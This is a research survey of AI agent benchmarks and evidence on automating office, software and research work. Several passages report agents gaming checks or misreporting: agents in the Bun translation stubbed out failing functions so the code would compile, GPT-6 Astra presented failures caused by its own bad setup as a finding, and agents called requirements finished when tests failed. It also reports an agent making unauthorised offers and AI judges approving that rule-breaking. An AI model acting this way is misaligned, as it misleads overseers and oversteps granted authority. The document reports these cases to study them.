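A very low score can also mislead when there is no human score to compare it with. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 office tasks of the kind a firm might give an intern, which take a person 2.3 hours each on average. Code checks the finished files and deducts points for damage that the user would have to repair. The best model scored only 17.91, but the human workers scored only 27.79. The models that Zhou and colleagues name are all Chinese, so the leading American models might have come closer to the human score or passed it.

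### Why one model gets such different scores

GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of the time on GDPval, scored 34.3% on JobBench, and a little over 20% on the first version of APEX-Agents. Task length cannot be the main reason these results differ, because GPT-5.2 did far better on GDPval than on APEX-Agents, which has shorter tasks. Brand and Burnham give average times of seven hours for GDPval and two for APEX-Agents.

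Among similar tasks, models do worse on longer ones. On GDPval, their win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as the tasks became longer. The median project on the Remote Labor Index took more than twice as long as the median published GDPval task, which must account for some of the lower scores on the Remote Labor Index.

The context that comes with a task probably explains more of GPT-5.2's results. A typical GDPval request includes where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and what the finished file should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed much of this guidance, cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. On APEX-Agents and JobBench, much of the work is finding the right files and deciding which ones to trust.

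File types matter most when comparing these tasks with freelance projects. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of video, 3D models and design. Even slides were difficult for models in 2025. GPT-5 made serious formatting errors in 86% of its PowerPoint files, and black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs. After OpenAI instructed it to convert its files to images and look at them before finishing, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five points. Text that runs off a slide is visible in an image, but a 3D model or a video is harder to check.

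The benchmarks also define success differently. A model can win a GDPval comparison with flawed work if the expert's version has worse flaws, or if the grader prefers the model's layout. JobBench gives no credit for a chain of steps if one step is wrong. On the Remote Labor Index, one bad drawing can make a client reject an otherwise sound project.

### Too self-contained to show full automation

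Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index in February 2026. They expected progress on all three to come with real usefulness, but mostly as better assistants for isolated tasks. They thought even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. None of the three benchmarks requires the agent to agree with anyone on what the work should be, or to carry on many pieces of work at once in systems full of other people's files, as office workers do.

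Agents' scores on APEX-Agents have risen from 30% in February to about 75%, which suggests that models can learn to search an unfamiliar folder and ignore what is irrelevant. This weakens the argument that messy files will be a lasting obstacle to automation. It doesn't weaken the argument about deciding what to do, because somebody had still written a clear question and made sure that the folder contained the answer.

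Tests that give an agent a single request, with nobody to answer its questions, may also miss some recent progress. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can ask a question when the answer could change the result, and continue with other parts of the work while it waits.

### Which jobs the tests cover

Even perfect scores would describe only the work that researchers have chosen to test. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of these tasks to the occupations and skills in the US government's catalogue, and the model's matches agreed with human annotators' about 90% of the time.

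Most of the test examples involve computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. The researchers classed 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%.

The coverage of skills is just as uneven. Test examples concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. Very few examples involve dealing with other people, although nearly every job does. Wang and colleagues think developers favour work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. A manager's work often lacks both. For example, the effects of reorganising a department may take a year to appear, and other things will have changed by then.

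Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* applies a similar method to 29 benchmarks. It counts a task as covered if at least five test examples match it. The benchmarks cover at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations, and Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Those hours include physical work, which computer agents could not do. Mercor calls its results provisional, and the true coverage is higher because it left out tests that models have already mastered. Coverage can be narrow even within one field, as in law, where the tests include many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

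Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject broad coverage in *GDPx*, arguing that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors that gain most from the strongest models. Their test covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored only 12% when the test came out on November 2. GPT-6.2 Astra takes the lead in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). This choice of fields makes sense for forecasting AI companies' revenue, but it is much less useful for forecasting employment, because many of the people whose jobs are in question work in the fields left out.

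The table sorts kinds of work by the best results on these tests. Several of them have no human score, so "close" is only a rough judgement.

| Kind of task | How models do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, spreadsheets and slides, with all the material supplied | Match or beat experts | GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons on GDPval (Brand and Burnham) |
| Questions in banking, consulting and law, with a cluttered folder | Close | Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% (Mercor) |
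| Short texts that a manager could use without edits | Close | About 65% of tasks in late 2025 (Bove) |
| Accounting across several programs | Close | Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.8% (Mercor) |
| Short texts of superior quality | Fail at least half the time | Never above 50% in late 2025 (Bove) |
| Analysis that has to reconcile conflicting sources | Often fail | Claude Opus 4.7 earned 45.9% of the credit on JobBench (Li and colleagues) |
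| Complete video, 3D and design projects | Fail more often than they succeed | Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index |
| Difficult specialist work, such as chip design | Mostly fail | The best model scored 12% across 11 fields in early November 2026 (Kan and colleagues) |
| Managing and dealing with other people | Hardly tested | 1.4% of test examples involve management (Wang and colleagues) |

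## Software, mathematics and research: long tasks with checkable results

Agents have completed some of their largest projects in software, where a program can check much of the work. In May 2026, one engineer used Anthropic's Claude to translate all of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in 11 days. He estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year. An early version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the translation. Two months later, on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could not make a one-minute animated advertisement that a client would accept.

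### Why checkable work is easier for models

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. If the problem is to write a program, a computer can test millions of attempts without a human grader. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits this kind of training with the gains in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction.

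Checks also help an agent while it works. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and identifies the faulty line. The agent can then correct the line and try again within seconds. An agent designing a bathroom gets no such immediate feedback when it chooses tiles the client will dislike.

Mathematics has an even stricter check. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A model can therefore try many bad arguments without any being accepted. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Many other mathematical problems have a definite answer that a program can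 compare with the correct one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of such problems, and that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

Checkability is probably not the only reason for these results. Code and mathematics are also text, and models train on enormous quantities of both. AI companies employ many programmers, which gives them a reason to work on coding first. But familiarity with text cannot be the whole explanation, because METR, the evaluation organisation, has found models to be weak at some written work that is hard to check. In November 2026 it had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

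### Translating Bun in 11 days

Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves. Bun leaked memory when they forgot, and it could crash when they released the same memory twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making the project look good.

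He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express patterns from the Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He then had agents translate three files as a trial before they translated all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers were given the new code without the reasoning behind it and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and wrote around 1,300 lines a minute.

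None of this code worked at first. After the agents resolved circular dependencies between parts of the program, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's software divided among the agents. Once Bun would start, the agents began working through its existing tests, which include more than a million checks. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked for the old program and the new one. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

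Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's files by running commands that affected the whole project. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, which stopped appearing within a few hours. Before merging, he also confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped them.

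The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. That figure excludes Sumner's time and the cost of the tests, which existed before he began. A company with few tests for its software would have to write them first or find the errors in some other way.

Some errors got past even a million checks. Sumner counts 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some users' projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently none of the tests did. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version and runs 2% to 5% faster.

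The new Bun is also in everyday use. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account.

The old program made this project unusually well defined, because it showed what the new one should do in almost every situation. A team building a new product must decide that for itself. The translation was also easy to divide, because many agents could work on different files at the same time as long as they followed the same guide. For both reasons, the project does not show that agents can now do any software project that would take three engineers a year.

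### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks. It uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the human time for each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own trial runs.

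An agent then attempts each task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/β).

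The table shows an imaginary model with a 50% horizon of two hours and β equal to 1.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would require many more tasks, all very short.

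A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

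METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do two hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Code can pass its tests and still be rejected by a colleague, and performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge the agents' work as a whole instead.

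METR would not count the Bun translation as a single task of several thousand hours either. Its long tasks are meant to be hard to split into independent pieces, such as a bug where each fix reveals another problem. Much of the translation could be split by file, which helps explain how agents could finish it when no model had a measured horizon anywhere near that long.

### The latest estimates and their uncertainty

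In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. On the new estimates, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

The larger set soon became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. By March, METR (2026) was warning that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of the longest ones, or is beyond all of them. The May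 measurements can therefore show that a strong model has a long horizon, but not reliably whether it is 20 hours or 60.

METR published new results on November 20, using much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its full title. According to Newsroom America, some of these capabilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement remains weaker than coding.

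Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Once models could do the shorter ones, they needed little improvement to do the longer ones, so horizons rose quickly. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes, so the measure is less misleading for current models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes, than for the early part of the trend.

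### Longer freelance projects are no harder for AI

The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index, using the hours professionals had reported for each project. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, and the Center decided not to report time horizons for the index.

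The curve gives meaningless horizons on data like these. Suppose that a model succeeds at 15.8% of projects, as Fable 5 did, and that success barely depends on project length (β = 0.05). If the typical project takes 11.5 hours, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about a ten-billionth of a second. If success rises with length, β is negative, and the "horizon" becomes the length above which the model usually succeeds.

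The index mixes very different kinds of work, which is probably why length predicts so little. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game may not take a skilled person long, but agents cannot yet do either well. They can finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours. The type of project is therefore a better guide to whether agents can do it than the time it takes a person. Length may still matter among tasks of a similar kind. GDPval's office tasks vary less in format, and models did worse on the longer ones.

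The evidence for a completely flat relation is not very strong. Fable 5 had 38 successes in the July results and GPT-5.5 had 15, so dividing them by project length leaves only a few in each group, and chance could hide a modest decline. Chance would be much less likely to hide a steep decline like the one in the table above. Claude Fable 5.2, with 99 successes, would allow a better test.

A forecaster can't apply a time horizon measured on software tasks to remote work in general. A statement such as "AI can now do week-long tasks" is incomplete without the kind of task. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so the rate of improvement may carry over better than the length of the horizon. But the freelance projects suggest that some fields may have no meaningful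 horizon to track.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, reports that agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at complex work on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

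Checkability alone does not seem to explain how well agents perform, because the figure for inference code is low even though a programmer can run such code, compare its output with the correct output and time it. Inference code also has to work with a large existing system and specialised hardware, and a change that speeds up one part can slow down another. An agent can measure the result and learn that it has failed, but that may not be enough for it to find a better design.

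The 46% success rate also shows that METR's tasks are much easier than ordinary research work. On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon and β equal to 1 would complete about 84% of three-hour tasks, but a 46% success rate at three hours corresponds to a horizon of only about 2.6 hours. Part of this difference comes from how the two organisations count human time. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so they may do in three hours what would take the newcomers METR times a day. The rest presumably comes from unclear instructions, messy code and results that no automatic test can score.

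OpenAI's figures cover work that its researchers chose to give to agents. If the researchers have learned which tasks to hand over, some of the rise since March comes from choosing tasks better. They may equally have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the figures understate how much the agents have improved.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000. At those prices, the company is evidently paying to speed up research, not to reduce its wage bill. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, and in its September report, people set the priorities and judged the results.

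### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on this question comes from METR, which measured the effect of newer models on a single piece of research and then studied a whole company.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised experiment in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Both groups used AI, and the two models came out within months of each other, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But this was a pilot with one task, whose result could be measured by timing the script, so it does not show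 that researchers finish whole projects 1.8 times as fast.

METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

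| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and weaken the case for a doubling. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look slower by comparison but leave the case for a doubling largely intact.

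A company can speed up its progress by hiring more people or buying more chips, as well as by using AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, that guess implies that AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast.

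Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the stated grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. The estimate of a doubling is best read as the judgement of well-informed assessors, partly supported by the published index.

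The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it may meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The published estimates cannot settle the disagreement, because the interval for the index runs from well below two to well above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

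Agents' results on research problems have also improved since the summer. In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people would need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement. After more than $10,000 of agent runs, which it called preliminary, METR put the agents' "expenditure horizon", a measure in dollars instead of hours, at between $0 and $3,000. By September 23, Claude Mythos 5.2 had done so well on a budget version of the speedrun that METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of these results before METR approved it.

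METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. A company can double its rate of progress without full automation. If agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers can try more ideas in a month, even if they still choose every idea. Most of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models could be improving at coding twice as fast as before while improving much more slowly at choosing research directions or advising an accountant's clients.

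## Working inside an organisation: context, judgement and learning

Employees rarely receive complete instructions. A manager at a fund accounting firm might ask whether there is any reason not to send a new client its first reports today, without knowing that one share price is a hundred times too high. The employee has to find the error unprompted and judge whether to hold the reports back. By the next quarter, a good employee would also know to check that price first.

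A job therefore involves several things that separate tasks leave out: finding unstated context, choosing what to do, keeping up with changing rules, noticing one's own mistakes, and improving over months. The agents that translated Bun needed to do little of this. Researchers have tested agents on these demands by trying to hand over their own work to them and by building simulated companies.

### Epoch AI tries to hand over its own work

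In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, picked three tasks from his organisation's work and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the results and his forecasts of when an agent would produce something he would use.

| Task | What went wrong | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
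|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over 40 parameters | Many predictions were far from the original's, and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | The prose was stilted and inaccurate even after about 40 comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The agent invented the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

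The last task is tedious but easy for a person, and takes Ho about two hours. While one agent was mishandling the footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could step in.

Ho does not expect to lose his job as soon as agents can do all three tasks. For example, even if a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks it is hard to know which tasks will delay automation until the easier ones have been automated.

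Epoch later expanded this attempt into a collection of tasks that its staff do regularly, and graded the models by the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met 65% of the grading criteria. Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

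In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A compiler would have rejected faulty code, but there is no equivalent automatic check for a badly designed experiment, and a colleague who trusted the report would have been misled about the models' abilities.

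Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. But when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it crammed in far too much information, despite having many examples of Epoch's style. A human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average score could stay near 65% even as AI takes over more of the work.

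In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's own index of general capability. None met the standard for employees. All these tasks come from one research organisation, and a firm that mostly needed basic charts would have judged the models more favourably.

### Requests that leave out the problem

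The request about the new client's reports is one of 130 tasks in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), collected from professionals in healthcare and finance. The agent gets a folder of 13 files. One file lists a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The agent must find the error and recommend holding back the reports until someone corrects it, without flagging prices that follow the firm's policy as errors.

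In a healthcare task, a clinician asks for a quick look at lab results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a form of facial paralysis. The patient's chart mentions neck pain after moving heavy furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery. Answering well means insisting that a tear be ruled out before the patient goes home, even though the clinician asked only about the lab results.

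Requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 on GDPval, and the folders contain roughly 20 times as many files as GDPval's. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and the typical task has around 50. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. Median pass rates across the 30 model configurations were 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

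These pass rates are low partly because an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. An agent that met each of 48 criteria 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 23% of its attempts. When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 passed about 60%. But some criteria matter more than others. An agent could find the $26 million error, recommend releasing the reports before anyone had corrected it, and still pass at the 90% threshold, because it would miss only one of that task's 20 criteria.

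*HANDBOOK.md Agents*, a page from Surge AI, the company that built DAYJOB, also gives a result for 50 professional tax assignments. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts, even though an attempt had to meet only 95% of the criteria to pass. The example of the imaginary accountant is therefore generous in assuming that an agent can prepare complicated returns to a professional standard.

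DAYJOB combines several difficulties, so a low score does not show which of them caused the failure. *FDE-GYM* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates them by giving agents the same tasks with less and less information. The agent plays a software vendor's engineer working inside a customer's organisation. In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box to show the board. But the company is losing money because a script wrongly blames a contractor for some of its downtime, and the resulting disputes hold up its credits. The vice president has said this system is outside the project.

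A score of 0 means the customer's business is no better off, and 1 means the agent did as well as an expert's solution.

| What the instructions contained | Scores of the three leading models |
|---|---|
| The real problem, with the rules and constraints that apply | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| The real problem only | 0.39 to 0.62 |
| The customer's original request, which may be about the wrong problem | At most 0.08 lower than with the real problem only |

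The leading models' performance fell only a little when they had to work out what the real problem was, but much more when they had to discover the rules, such as which contract clause applied or who had to approve a change. In the most realistic version, the best configuration resolved only 14 of 95 tasks.

Models often failed even when they had all the key information. The best configuration obtained every key fact from the customer's staff on 23 tasks, but achieved at least 80% of the expert's improvement on only 10 of them. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, found something similar in 101 programming assignments whose requirements were spread among 26 simulated colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests it passed by about 16 percentage points,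 but it completed no more assignments.

In these assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to ask again when a colleague put off answering. They also reported requirements as complete when the code failed its tests, which happened for 31% of the requirements they called finished.

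### A day in a simulated company

In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an agent works with colleagues in a simulated small software company. One task is to move unfinished work into the next planning period, notify the people responsible, upload a report on the code and revise it after feedback from a project manager. *WorkWorlds* (2026) criticises this design because each task creates or resets its own environment. Unlike a real firm, the company has no past operations to look back on, and its employees do not have different perspectives.

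Employees also handle many tasks at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports tests in which the completion rate of three agent systems fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of simultaneous tasks rose from 12 to 46. The systems ran out of memory for the details, and information from one task interfered with another.

The best models have become much better at this kind of work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments and includes work only its colleagues can do. New events force it to change its priorities during the day. It succeeds only if it meets every obligation and does nothing the company prohibits. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18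 models succeeded on fewer than 20% of the days.

Fable 5.2's result suggests that language models can manage a working day at least to some extent, but real projects last for weeks, during which early mistakes can spread. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 11 professional projects with 150 subtasks, in which the agent has to build on its own earlier work as new material and client feedback arrive. In a refinancing project, for example, the findings of an investigation shape the loan terms, which then go into a financial model.

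Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the finished projects, with 65.0 out of 100. Every system scored between 11 and 19 points lower on the final package than on its subtasks. One system's closing memo and task register gave different reasons for the project's delay, and another package still listed an abandoned design decision as current. Some of the drop may come from the grading, because the final rubric also checks whether the files are consistent, though a client would want that too.

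Company rules can also change during the work. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to find its own tasks in an employee's messages, calendar and files. In its example, three training runs finish at an AI lab, and the lab then decides that staff may compare runs only if they used the same data. An agent that missed the new rule could break it by doing exactly what a colleague asked.

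*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps the technical side of the work easy, so that most of the difficulty comes from other people. Its 100 tasks cover 60 occupations. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who must handle a network broadcast displacing a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra correctly rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. On two of three attempts, though, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. It later tried to withdraw one of these offers, but the advertiser had already seen it.

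| What the agent had to get right | Share of checks that models passed |
|---|---|
| Work it could do alone with the material it had | 92.8% |
| Work that depended on its relationship to other people | 69.7% |
| Of that work, protecting confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 61.3% |

At the higher reasoning setting, agents' failures to act fell by 30%, but their failures to hold back from things they shouldn't do fell by only 10%. Across 15 models, the correlation between general capability and keeping confidences was only 0.30, compared with 0.87 for everything else Barres and colleagues checked. The confidentiality finding depends on just 36 checks, on which human reviewers and the AI judge agreed less often than usual. If it holds up, forecasters cannot assume that discretion will improve at the same pace as other skills.

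All the colleagues in CoworkerBench are language models, which may be more patient and cooperative than people. A real sales manager might well stop sharing information with the agent after the second unauthorised offer.

### Mistakes that the model does not notice

Ethan Mollick, whose definition of "jagged AGI" appeared earlier, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release on several open-ended projects. The faults he found were mostly in taste and judgement, and plain errors were no longer the main problem.

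For one project, Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before cities invited bids. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick evaluates business plans for a living, and he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had submitted this one. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, partly because he worried it would take customers' money without giving them enough for it. He suspected he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week, which is augmentation rather than the automation he had asked for.

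Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for an enjoyable website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but dull fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a childish game in which visitors rang bells. It also explained the rhythm and wording of poems very confidently, without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself.

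Mollick was not sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste. These were informal tests by one person, and a human web designer might also have needed several attempts. The cause matters less to an employer than the remedy, which in each case was a person who looked at the work and knew what was wrong with it. Checking the work may take little time, as it did here, but the employer still needs somebody with good judgement to do it.

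A second AI system may not be able to supply that judgement. Barres and colleagues gave five models the records of 446 simulated workdays and asked whether the agent had handled each day well, without showing them the specific checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. They often overlooked the problem, but in 39% of cases they described the act that broke the rules and approved of it. The models rated the agent's work as good in all 30 readings of the two days with unauthorised offers to the advertiser. Fable 5.2 wrote that the programming director had the authority to schedule the slot.

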